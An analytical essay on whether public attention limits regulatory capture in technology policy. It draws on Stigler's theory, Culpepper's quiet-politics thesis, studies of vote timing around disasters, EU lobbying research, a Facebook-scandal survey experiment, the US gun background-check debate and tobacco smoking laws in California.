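# Public Attention as a Check on Regulatory Capture in Technology Policy

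## The argument that attention protects regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars have alleged capture of railway, airline and broadcasting regulators, and more recently of the agencies that oversee banks and offshore drilling. A common reply is that capture depends on public inattention. Where voters care about a technology, as many do about social media or artificial intelligence, an official who sides with the companies risks losing votes, so the companies should find it harder to get favourable rules.

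The argument that public attention protects regulation has credible support in political science and is probably right for some issues. But it depends on several claims, and it can fail if one of them is false. A fairly exact account of what capture is and why people expect it helps show where the argument might fail.

### What counts as capture

The definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014), who edited the essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They believe people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it, and they propose a three-part test. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.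 An industry's gain does not by itself prove capture, since a firm can profit from a rule through luck, an official's mistake or the side effects of good policy.

Wallach observes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the volume, that even the editors' best example, the Civil Aeronautics Board that once controlled entry to American air routes, does not clearly pass this demanding test. He also thinks that critics use the word "capture" to avoid having to argue that a policy is bad. Two of the volume's chapters strengthen his doubts. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer interpret the leniency of American mine-safety regulators as a response to politics, with officials favouring mine owners more under Republican administrations and less after an accident that shocks the public. Christopher Carrigan acknowledges the bribes and gifts at the agency that oversaw drilling before the 2010 oil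 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but argues that the agency's push for more drilling followed a broad public consensus. If voters choose a government friendly to business, lenient regulation carries out their choice, and there is no capture for public attention to correct.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rules or starting again. Public attention could do a lot of good by reducing strong capture to weak capture, even if it never ended capture entirely.

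Capture can do damage in two opposite directions. In one, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, rules end up weaker than lawmakers intended, or agencies stop enforcing them. Preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own, often stricter, rules, can have this effect. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that stopped US states from applying their mortgage laws to nationally chartered lenders.

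Entry-barrier capture produces rules that shield established firms from newcomers. Such rules can look tough, and some do real good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. He says much the same of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A voter who judges rules only by their strictness will miss this kind of harm and may even support the rules that cause it.

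### Why capture is the expected result

The standard explanation starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who asked why some groups organise and others do not. As *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley, 2015) summarises his argument, small groups have the advantage because each member has a large stake in the shared interest and so a reason to contribute. According to ProMarket (2021), the Chicago economist George Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers will beat unorganised consumers.

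Stigler's running example in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) was the American quota on imported oil. He estimated that it cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each American at the time. Hardly anyone would study trade policy, let alone join a campaign, to save $25. The quota was worth about as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash, shared among far fewer recipients.

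Why did the industry not simply ask for the cash, which would have cost the public half as much? Because new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share of it, Stigler answered. He generalised the point: any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, he noted, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Railways used the same machinery against lorries. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, and half that if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Regulation, he concluded, "is acquired by the industry" as a rule, and works mainly for its benefit. (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

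Stigler offered an explanation for why elections mostly fail to stop regulatory capture. People vote rarely, and each vote is for a candidate's whole programme. Because of this issue bundling, a candidate may lose no votes by taking an unpopular stand on one issue. Stigler listed oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies, unnecessary navy shipyards and other examples, and remarked that no politician can hold office on the combined support of the people who oppose each of them. Meanwhile, every industry that a legislator turns away has good reason to fund a more obliging successor.

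The same article also offers a starting point for the opposite view. Stigler thought that a direct and informed vote would reject the oil quota. He also thought that weakly held majority views would count for more if citizens could get information more easily, or if a single vote were more likely to matter. News coverage makes information easier to get, so by this reasoning it should give those views more weight. According to *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist 2006), Peltzman later argued that larger transfers of wealth provoke public opposition that an industry struggles to overcome, which gives even a powerful industry a reason to limit what it seeks.

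James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, found capture theory much too simple. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, describes his alternative, which sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from a Stanford Graduate School of Business lecture slide (2001).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
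|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (works on rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

The oil quota is an example of client politics, the category where capture is most likely. Pollution limits and workplace-safety rules are examples of entrepreneurial politics, in which certain firms bear the costs and the public benefits. By Olson's logic, such rules should hardly exist. Yet governments have made a great many of them since the late 1960s, against bitter opposition from business, and Eisner and colleagues judge that the economic theory of capture does little to explain them. The category is called entrepreneurial because somebody (a politician, a campaigner, sometimes a reporter) has to rouse the public before the rules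 can pass, so public attention should matter most in this category. DeLong credits the legal scholar Peter Schuck with the awkward question of what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed, which is close to the normal situation with a new technology.

Another political scientist, William Gormley, sorted issues by their complexity and their salience, meaning how much they matter to voters. He named four patterns (board room, hearing room, street-level and operating room politics) that differ in who takes part and what tends to go wrong. Adding complexity is useful because people can care a great deal about a subject and still be unable to follow the rules on it. This leaves the decisions to experts, many of whom work for the industry.

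### Quiet and noisy politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper turned these ideas into a thesis about business power, writing in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The chapter summarises his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (usually dated 2011), which studies corporate control, especially hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Culpepper uses "quiet politics" for decisions made with little public attention, where organised business has the advantage, and "noisy politics" for the opposite.

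*Quiet politics*, Understanding Society's review of the book, reports Culpepper's finding that in all four countries the winning rules were the ones that managers of large firms preferred, often against substantial political opposition. Managers lobbied well, legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise, and business people sat on the committees that drafted the rules. In the Netherlands, a former chief executive chaired one such committee in 1997, which included pension funds and the stock exchange but not the unions. It made forty recommendations for voluntary good practice, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Self-regulation failed, but the outcome suited managers well enough because they kept their takeover defences, which mattered most to them.

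Executive pay in Switzerland, by contrast, became a public issue after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned how much the managers of failing companies had been earning. Campaigners gathered the signatures needed for a popular vote on pay. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013 (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

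In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, published ten years after the book, Culpepper (2021) placed his thesis between two rival views of democracy. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold that business is weak in advanced capitalist countries and that decisive voters set the course of economic policy. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson hold that concentrated wealth threatens to overwhelm democratic government. Culpepper agrees with Iversen and Soskice that voters can discipline politicians, but thinks public attention is finite and so reaches only a few issues. He agrees with Hacker and Pierson that resources are very unequal, but denies that this settles every fight, because the poorer side can sometimes win by drawing press coverage and, with it, public concern. The outcome ultimately depends on whether governments think voters are watching.

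By 2021 he was worried about that link, because coverage evens the contest only if people get the same news, and partisan outlets now often cover different stories.

Business can also win when the public is paying attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss companies defeated a proposed inheritance tax at a referendum by warning that investment would leave. German banks deliberately drew public attention to a technical dispute. They persuaded other firms and unions that stricter European capital requirements (the amount of its own funds a bank must have to cover losses) would cut off credit to smaller businesses, and the EU loosened the requirements. The tactic can also fail. When large British companies warned in 2016 of the cost of leaving the EU, their opponents called it "Project Fear", and the companies lost. So the thesis is best read as a claim that public attention makes business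 less likely to win. Attention takes away business's initial advantage, and the result then depends a lot on who persuades the public. Measuring the size of this effect across issues in general would require statistical analysis, which a study of takeover rules in four countries cannot provide.

### Caring, coverage and agreement

Researchers often measure salience by counting news stories. This count, called media salience, is a convenient but imperfect stand-in, since a newspaper can run a story for weeks without changing a single vote. Majorities in opinion polls are an even worse guide, because respondents are answering questions about a subject the pollster raised. In a Harris poll that Carpenter and Moss cite, 69% of Americans wanted stricter regulation of banks and financial services and 73% wanted it for food safety, but those figures don't show whether anyone would change their vote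 over either issue.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler's *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026) distinguishes voters' preferences from salience, or how much an issue matters to them. They argue that politicians may see no point in antagonising an industry over a reform that voters have come to favour but still rank low. In research they cite on immigration, for example, far-right parties gained mainly because the issue came to matter more to voters, and much less because voters changed their views on it.

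Salience can change quickly. In March 2014, 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, which Morgan and Ibsen contrast with the issue's complete dominance a few years later. Politicians therefore have to worry about latent opinion, the views that people hold but do not act on until an event brings the issue to mind. The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1961 that it was nearly the only kind of opinion that makes people in government anxious, because they cannot tell whether it will become active. It often becomes active after a focusing event, which is a sudden disaster, crisis or scandal that draws public attention to a problem. When Culpepper and colleagues had people in four countries read about a data scandal at Facebook, the readers became more supportive of regulating technology companies and attached more importance to the issue.

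Scholars disagree about how much anyone can influence the public attention an issue receives. Morgan and Ibsen hold that no issue is quiet or noisy by nature, though technical ones are more likely to stay quiet. Culpepper replies that some issues, such as income tax and immigration, are noisy nearly everywhere. If he is right, campaigners on a technical subject will find it much harder to attract attention than those working on tax or immigration.

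### The argument in six steps

Anyone who relies on public attention to protect regulation is committed to all of the following.

1. Voters notice what officials do on the issue. Most regulation is dull, and following it takes time that few people have. Knowing that a technology is in the news is also a long way from knowing how one's own representative voted on one amendment.

2. Voters want something other than what the industry wants. They may not. People who enjoy a cheap or convenient service can side with the company that sells it, and companies can win people over, as the Swiss and German cases show. When voters agree with the industry, more attention strengthens its hand.

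3. Voters will vote on it. Issue bundling is the obstacle here. Someone who dislikes her senator's stand on data privacy may like his stand on taxes, and think taxes matter more.

4. Voters can reach the officials who decide. Many of the decisions belong to agencies and courts, and Carpenter and Moss note that an agency can wear regulation down without voters ever having approved it at an election. Preemption can also take a question away from the state or city where the industry's opponents are strongest.

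5. Voters stay attentive long enough. After a law passes comes rulemaking, the stage when an agency writes the detailed rules that put it into effect, and by then the reporters have usually gone home. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, is the classic warning. As Eisner and colleagues tell it, farmers who shipped by rail at first kept the commission on their side. Then the farmers lost political power and the issue lost salience, the commission turned to the railways for support, and from 1920 a new law had it enforcing minimum rates to keep them profitable.

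6. Voters thereby get better rules. An aroused public may settle for a gesture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish that same commission, because it satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising almost nothing. (His letter was a prediction by an interested party, as Carpenter and Moss stress, and no proof that the commission behaved that way.) The public may also get strict rules that happen to suit incumbents, or no rules at all. The record from corporate scandal to changed policy is mixed, especially in the United States, according to Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an introduction to a recent book on the subject by Culpepper and Taeku Lee.

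### A legislator's arithmetic

An invented example shows how the steps depend on one another. Suppose that siding with an industry brings a legislator campaign help worth 1 percentage point of vote share, but she loses 4 points if voters discover what she did. On an issue that gets little public attention, the chance of discovery might be 5%. Her expected loss is then 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points, for a net gain of 0.8 points. On an issue that gets a lot of attention, with a 60% chance of discovery, her expected loss is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, for a net loss of 1.4 points. Siding with the industry hurts her on balance once the chance of discovery passes 25%. Culpepper's thesis describes roughly this situation.

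If the chance of discovery is still 60% but she would lose only 0.5 points when discovered, because most of her voters care more about other issues or because many of them like the industry, her expected loss falls to 0.3 points. Siding with the industry is again to her advantage. More publicity would not deter her, since even if discovery were certain, she would lose 0.5 points and gain 1.

In general, attention deters her only if the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss she would suffer from it exceeds what the industry offers. Press coverage mainly raises the chance. The loss depends on whether voters disagree with the industry and whether they will vote on that disagreement, and even heavy coverage can leave both unchanged. An industry that expects trouble might also raise its help to 2.5 points, which would exceed even the 2.4-point expected loss in the noisy case.

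Latent opinion affects a legislator through her guess about the future. Voters need not be watching on the day she votes, as long as she thinks they might be by election day. This calculation does not apply to the head of an agency, who never stands for election. Voters can influence him only through the politicians who appoint him or set his budget, and those politicians make their own calculations.

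## What studies of many issues find

Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman from Minnesota, once described how legislators decide. When a company that supports them cares a great deal about an issue and nobody else in the district will ever hear of it, he said, "the special interest will get its way". His account is hard to test across many issues because reporters don't choose which bills to cover at random. If legislators side with donors less often on bills that get heavy coverage, the coverage may have restrained them. But those bills probably also differ from obscure ones in how much is at stake, how the parties line up and how strongly voters feel, and any of these could explain why legislators voted differently.

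### Disasters as a natural experiment

*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) gets round this problem by looking at disasters. An evening news programme lasts half an hour, so when a hurricane or a mass shooting fills it, Congress gets less time. On 17 June 2015, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The next day, the House of Representatives voted on a bill to repeal a tax on medical devices. The shooting had nothing to do with medical devices, but it made people less likely to hear about the vote. This is a natural experiment because chance decides which votes get less coverage, much as a coin toss would in a planned experiment.

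Balles and colleagues studied 666 House votes on the final passage of bills between 2005 and 2018, or about 217,000 decisions by individual members. They counted only the deadliest natural disasters, accidents, terrorist attacks and mass shootings. They confirmed that local television and newspapers carried less national politics around those events, and they left out votes on bills related to the events.

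To work out what each district wanted, they also took records of which organisations had supported or opposed each bill and matched them to campaign donors in the district. If more than 62.5% of the donors linked to either side were on the same side, they treated that side as the district's position. They dropped closer splits. Members voted with their district's position, measured this way, 74.1% of the time.

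About $11,000 more from groups opposed to the district's position is associated with 8.3 percentage points more votes against the district on ordinary days, and 20.8 points more on days when disaster coverage is at its peak. Money from groups that agree with the district shows no such change, and disasters make no general difference to how often members vote with their districts. The effect appears only when donors and the district disagree, and it is clearest when the district is heavily on one side. Weber's account predicts this pattern. In a thousand random reassignments of the disaster days, none produced an effect as large.

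The figure for ordinary days is less reliable than the difference between ordinary days and days with a disaster. Groups often give to politicians who already agree with them, so a donation may not have changed anyone's vote. When Balles and colleagues analyse the parties separately, the 8.3 points shrink to 2.4 for Democrats and 3.1 for Republicans, which suggests that much of the original figure reflects members voting with their party. The disaster comparison largely avoids this problem because the donations were made before the disaster.

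It is uncertain how much disasters strengthen the link between donations and votes against the district, because only 63 of the 666 votes fell on peak days and a few very large donations strongly affect the estimate. When the most extreme donations are capped, a typical difference in donations (one standard deviation) falls from about $11,000 to $3,600. That smaller difference is associated with 13.6 points more votes against the district on ordinary days and a further 4.5 points on disaster days. Disasters therefore strengthen the link by about a third in this estimate, but more than double it in the main estimate.

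A bigger worry is that the study uses donors to represent voters. Donors are few and richer than average, and the method often assigns them the position of the industry they work in. A bank employee who gives to a candidate may be counted as sharing the position of her part of the banking industry. On a sceptical reading, the study compares one set of donors with another. Balles and colleagues answer that their measure correlates strongly with the results of Californian ballot measures and with opinion surveys, which suggests it is reliable for the average bill, though not necessarily for every bill.

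On disaster days, the relationship between money from opposing groups and votes against the district does not differ significantly, in statistical terms, between members in competitive and safe seats, or between retiring members and the rest. An extra $10,000 from these groups goes with 8.6 additional points of votes against the district in competitive seats and 11.8 in safe ones, and with 10.2 points for retiring members and 11.2 for the rest. If members hide from voters because they fear losing their seats, one might expect the increase to be largest in competitive seats and absent among retiring members.

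This is some evidence against an electoral explanation, but it does not rule one out. Close seats and retiring members each supply only 5 to 7% of the observations, so the study could easily miss a real difference. A close race also makes campaign money more valuable, so theory gives no clear prediction about competitive seats. Retiring members may also still care what people at home think of them. *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (2024), a research review by the same authors, describes a result more favourable to the electoral explanation, in which local television coverage brings members closer to their constituents only where there is some electoral competition. Still, the disaster study gives better evidence that attention matters than that fear of defeat is the reason.

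Some of the effect comes from party leaders, who control the timetable. When different parties controlled the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, votes on peak disaster days involved about nine more majority-party members whose donors wanted the bill and whose districts did not. The average was about seven. Bills that leaders brought forward on disaster days were also 15 percentage points more likely to reach a final vote the same day. Neither pattern appeared when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers.

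### Choosing the moment

A president has more control over timing than any representative because he can sign an executive order on any day. These orders have the force of law and need no vote in Congress. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2019) compared the dates of 1,647 orders signed between 1979 and 2016 with the contents of the evening news.

Presidents facing a hostile Congress tended to sign executive orders the day before a busy news day. If the next day's top three stories took up five more minutes of airtime, the probability of a signing rose by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. The link held for predictable news, such as campaign events and sport, but not for unpredictable news, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. It was strongest for orders on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. The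 next day's news matters because coverage on the day of signing tends to show the ceremony and the White House's account of the order, while Congress's reaction appears a day later.

Djourelova and Durante did not record who gained from the orders, so their results show that presidents avoid scrutiny but not that industries benefit. Some of the distracting news was about the president, who may have created it himself. They too found little sign of a purely electoral motive: second-term presidents, who cannot run again, timed their orders no differently from first-term ones, and election years made no difference.

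Both studies find strategic timing under divided government. Presidents time their orders, and House leaders their votes, only when the other party has enough power to make trouble. Coverage seems to hurt a politician most when a prominent opponent is ready to criticize. On many technical questions in regulation, there may be no such opponent because both parties are content to leave the subject alone.

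### Who wins on quiet and noisy issues

Disasters take attention away from politics in general, but some researchers have studied what happens when a particular issue gains attention. Balles and colleagues' review describes a study by Matter and Stutzer of two internet copyright bills in Congress. At first, campaign contributions from the affected industries predicted which side legislators took. Then websites organised a protest, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day, and many legislators changed their position. After that, the contributions no longer predicted legislators' positions. Google and other internet companies also opposed the bills, so the public had a rich ally. The review also covers a study of American trade policy by Ponzetto and colleagues, which found that industries got less protection from foreign competition after an industrial accident put them in the news.

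In *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, Stevens and De Bruycker (2020) surveyed 183 lobbyists who had worked on 41 European Union policy issues. They counted a group as influential if it said it was and at least one other group agreed. They then estimated how a group's chance of being influential depends on the size of its staff, which they used as a measure of wealth, and on how much media coverage the issue received.

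| | Group with 1 staff member | Group with 50 staff members |
|---|---|---|
| **Little media coverage** | 3% | 70% |
| **Heavy media coverage** | 25% | 7% |

Stevens and De Bruycker attribute the reversal to a change in what officials need. When an issue gets little public attention, officials want expertise, which costs money to produce. When it gets a lot, they want to know what the public will accept, and a small campaign group can tell them that just as well as a large trade association can.

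The direction of this result fits Culpepper's thesis about quiet politics, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because they are a model's estimates for very small and very large groups, based on lobbyists' opinions of themselves and one another. Lobbyists may simply find it harder to credit a rich group with a result that everyone was fighting over. Unlike in the disaster study, chance did not decide which issues got coverage. A group can also be influential without changing the law. In the paper's own example, a proposed tax on financial transactions, a debt campaign with five staff was influential and a savings banks' association with more than thirty was not. Yet the EU had been discussing that tax since 2011 without adopting it, an outcome most banks could accept.

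*Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) examined six issues in a field that already drew public attention. Groups did better when the public agreed with them, but also when they had more money. This may be partly because rich groups can afford to show officials that the public is on their side. Public attention may therefore change how money helps a group without making it useless.

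Mark Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, found that when American firms lobbied as a bloc, they lost in Congress unless the public supported them. According to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, he examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's leading business lobby, had taken a position. He argues that the issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most coverage, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account.

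Smith's issues are therefore a poor guide to capture, because a quota for one industry or an exemption for a few firms will rarely unite all of business, and those are the cases in which Stigler expected the industry to win. Smith thinks business gains most by working with think tanks and similar organisations to change what the public believes. An industry that succeeds at this will appear in his data as having won with public support.

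Other large studies reach different conclusions. According to American Affairs, Martin Gilens compared survey answers on 1,779 policy questions with what the government did over the following four years. The views of average citizens had little or no effect, while those of the affluent had the most, ahead of business groups. That is hard to reconcile with Smith, although Gilens's average combines questions that hardly anyone followed with questions that dominated elections, so public opinion could matter for the second kind and still have little effect on the average. Frank Baumgartner and his co-authors followed nearly a hundred lobbying fights in Washington and found almost no relationship between money and policy change, which seems inconsistent with the 70% in the table above. One reason for their result was that rich and poor groups often fought on the same side.

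### What one news story does to its readers

None of these studies observes voters changing their minds. Culpepper and colleagues tried to observe this with the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier. They surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States twice in the spring of 2023. In the second survey, each person read one of two articles, chosen at random. One described how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, and the other was a bland report on a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States.

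Because the articles were assigned at random, the difference between the two groups shows the effect of the article about the scandal. Reading it raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by between 0.10 points (Britain) and 0.32 points (the United States) on a five-point scale. The researchers had not expected any effect in the United States. The article had a larger effect on how important readers said the issue was to them personally, which rose by 0.44 points on average. People on the right reacted about as much as people on the left.

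Culpepper and colleagues also report more dramatic figures, which are weaker evidence. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% to 50%. Among progressives who read it, the share rose from 53% to 63%. These figures compare the same readers before and after, with no control group, so some of the change could have come from other news in between or from answering the same questions twice.

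The third result concerns political action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The random comparison found a small rise in what people said they would do across the whole sample, but the rise was not statistically significant in France and Britain taken alone. The larger claim is that, among readers of the scandal article, those who came to see the issue as more important also became more willing to act. This is a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign people to care more. These readers had also started out unusually passive, and people who give low answers in one survey often give higher ones in the next, whatever they read in between.

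The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered people as much as the original scandal did. Participants answered questions right after reading it, without hearing the company's side, whereas a real campaign lasts months and the company replies. So the experiment supports the second step of the argument, that voters can come to want something the industry does not. It shows only the beginning of the third, because an issue that feels more important right after reading an article may not decide a vote a year later.

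Voters sometimes act on what they learn. In Brazil and Mexico, government audits exposed misconduct by some mayors, and Balles and colleagues' review reports that voters punished those mayors only where local media existed to spread the news. However, a combined analysis of several field experiments found that giving voters information directly made no difference to how they voted. Corruption is also an easy case because hardly anyone favours it, so a politician who is caught loses votes without gaining any. Regulation usually has both supporters and opponents, who may not care equally about it.

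### When the minority cares more

The gun debate in the United States is the standard example. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Federal law required licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to run background checks on gun buyers. In a Pew Research Center poll in January 2013, 85% of Americans favoured checks on private and gun-show sales. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, drafted a modest version that covered gun shows and online sales. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, six votes short of the 60 needed.

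Voters had noticed the issue, a very large majority wanted the change, and senators answer to voters directly. The problem was at the third step. In the same Pew poll, 23% of people who put gun rights first had at some point given money to an organisation involved in gun policy, compared with 5% of people who put gun control first.

An invented example shows how a small minority can outweigh a large majority. Suppose 85% of a senator's voters want background checks and 15% do not. Only 2% of those in favor would turn against her over the issue, but 20% of those opposed would. If she votes against the checks, she loses 0.85 × 0.02 = 1.7% of her voters. If she votes for them, she loses 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, so voting against them is safer.

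More attention does not necessarily help the majority. If news coverage doubles both groups' willingness to vote on the issue, the losses become 3.4% and 6%, and the case for siding with the minority grows stronger. Coverage helps the majority only if it rouses them proportionally more than the minority. In this example, with the opponents unchanged, the share of supporters who vote on the issue would have to rise from 2% to a little over 3.5%. Balles and colleagues' review describes a model by Matějka and Tabellini with a similar result. In the model, people with extreme views have more reason to follow politics, so candidates adjust their programmes to suit them, and moderate voters lose influence.

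Intensity explains only part of the 2013 result. A majority of senators voted for the checks, which would have passed the Senate under simple majority rule. Small rural states, where gun ownership is common, also have as many senators as California. The vote is not a clean case of regulatory capture either. Gun manufacturers had an interest in the outcome, but the National Rifle Association, the main group opposing the checks, could call on millions of members who sincerely agreed with it. Most banks and chemical companies lack that kind of support from their customers.

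The minority's hold was not complete. In May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the most significant federal gun law in almost thirty years, with the votes of 15 Republican senators. The act tightened background checks on buyers under 21, funded state crisis programmes, extended the ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence, and clarified which sellers need a licence and so must check their buyers.

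The law therefore rules out the strongest version of the intensity argument, in which a determined minority can block any reform. But it did not require checks on private sales in general, which 85% of the public had wanted nine years earlier. The Republican votes for it are also suggestive, though the numbers are small. Only two of the 15 Republicans who voted for it were standing for re-election that November, and four were about to retire.

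## Tobacco in American cities and statehouses

The tobacco industry relied on money and access, which on Culpepper's account should count for less when the public is watching. It never had a membership like the National Rifle Association's. A smokers' rights group that R. J. Reynolds had fostered in California had about 8,000 paying members in 1994, and people still accused it of being a front. Tobacco also allows an unusual comparison, because from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s the same companies fought the same kind of limits on indoor smoking before city councils, state legislatures and voters. They often lost in the councils but did much better in the legislatures.

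Much of the evidence comes from the tobacco industry's opponents. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, took part in many of the events described in *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), a history of Californian tobacco politics. But the book quotes at length from the companies' internal papers, which were written by people who had no wish to help him. Many of these papers became public through lawsuits.

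### Why councils were harder to win

In April 1977 the city council of Berkeley, California, voted 9–0 to restrict smoking in indoor public places. A few volunteers led by two lawyers, Peter Hanauer and Paul Loveday, had campaigned for the ordinance. They next tried the state legislature, where their bill never left committee. They then turned to the ballot, because California lets citizens put proposed laws, called propositions, to a popular vote. Proposition 5, on the November 1978 ballot, would have limited smoking in public places statewide, and early polls showed three-to-one support. Tobacco companies spent $6.4 million against it, ten times what its supporters spent, and 54% of voters rejected it. A milder version lost by the same margin in 1980.

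Both contests were well publicized. Voters heard a great deal about Proposition 5 in 1978, most of it from the industry, which outspent both candidates for governor combined. The industry's pollster had found that 71% of voters would support the measure if it cost taxpayers $0.5 million, but only 41% if it cost $20 million. Consultants working for the industry then put the cost at $43 million. Nearly half of that was for no-smoking signs in state buildings, and it came from a mistake in arithmetic. The consultants had calculated the square root of 207.2 million as 14.4 million instead of 14.4 thousand. Correcting the error cut the cost of the signs from $19.7 million to $19,700. The measure's supporters called press conferences to explain this, but few reporters followed the mathematics, and the industry ran a radio advertisement mocking the lower figure.

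After 1980 the campaigners went to councils one at a time. By May 1983 twenty-one Californian cities and counties had passed ordinances. San Francisco then passed a law on smoking at work, and the industry spent more than $1 million on a referendum to repeal it but lost by 1,259 votes. By October 1988, 158 cities and counties in California and 289 nationwide had tough workplace ordinances. A National Cancer Institute monograph from the early 1990s counted more than 700 local ordinances on tobacco and credited the strict ones to cities and counties rather than the states or the federal government. According to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (2012), no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law even at the end of 2001.

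Hanauer thought lobbyists could not beat campaigners who had "the ears of their neighbors and friends" on the council. He also reckoned that $125,000 spent in a single city went further than half a million dollars spent statewide. And the companies had to fight in many places at once. In mid-1991 their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, was dealing with 45 local battles in California, and according to an industry memo it had handled them by compromise, "not by killing them". The chairman of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had warned colleagues in 1986 that the industry could lose "in bits and pieces" what it was defending fairly well in the states.

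In Sacramento, the state capital, the tobacco industry defeated 37 bills to raise California's cigarette tax between 1967 and 1986. In the 1993–94 election cycle it spent about $4.2 million on lobbying there and gave $841,000 to legislators, candidates and party committees, according to *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995), which Glantz co-wrote. Willie Brown, the speaker of the state Assembly, had received about five times as much tobacco money since 1985 as any sitting member of Congress. The companies still keep many lobbyists in state capitals. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying contributions meals and gifts* found 994 state-level registrations for tobacco lobbying in 2021.

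Cities and state capitals therefore differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes came from public attention. Samuels and Glantz (1991), who studied several local campaigns in California, put most weight on organisation. In their account, health groups won when they committed serious time and resources, and otherwise the industry won more or less by default. On this view, campaigners had a good chance with city councils, but only if they organised.

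### What the money bought

California's Assembly and its voters reached opposite decisions on nearly the same tobacco measure. In June 1993 the Assembly passed AB 996, a bill the industry wanted, by 42 votes to 34. In November 1994 voters rejected the similar Proposition 188 in every Assembly district but one. Of the 42 members who had voted for the bill, 41 represented districts that later rejected the proposition. Members who voted for the bill had received an average of $22,970 from the industry since the mid-1970s, compared with $5,693 for those who voted against it.

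A majority of voters still favoured Proposition 188 in July 1994, and they rejected it only after an expensive campaign, seventeen months after the members' vote. The members therefore voted against a view that their constituents came to hold once they knew more, which is less serious than defying one they already held. The texts also differed in at least one way that mattered. AB 996, by Glantz and Balbach's account, would have spared existing local smoking ordinances, and Proposition 188 would have cancelled them.

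The averages cannot show whether money changed votes either. Aguinaga and colleagues report that influence seemed to run both ways in 1991–92, with larger contributions going along with friendlier records and friendlier legislators attracting larger contributions. Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, linked contributions to legislators' records in a number of states. They used simultaneous equations, a method that tries to estimate both effects together instead of treating the whole correlation as the effect of money. Their weak point is the measure of behaviour. They relied on scores from informants who worked on tobacco control, as the Californian studies did with a scale from 0 (strongly for the industry) to 10. Such people often know who takes tobacco money, and this could lower a legislator's score whatever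 he had done. (Brown scored 0.67.)

Contributions can also matter by affecting who wins office, without changing any legislator's mind. A week before the 1994 election, Philip Morris gave $125,000 to Steve Kuykendall, who was challenging an Assembly member with a record of supporting tobacco control. Kuykendall won so narrowly that absentee ballots decided the race.

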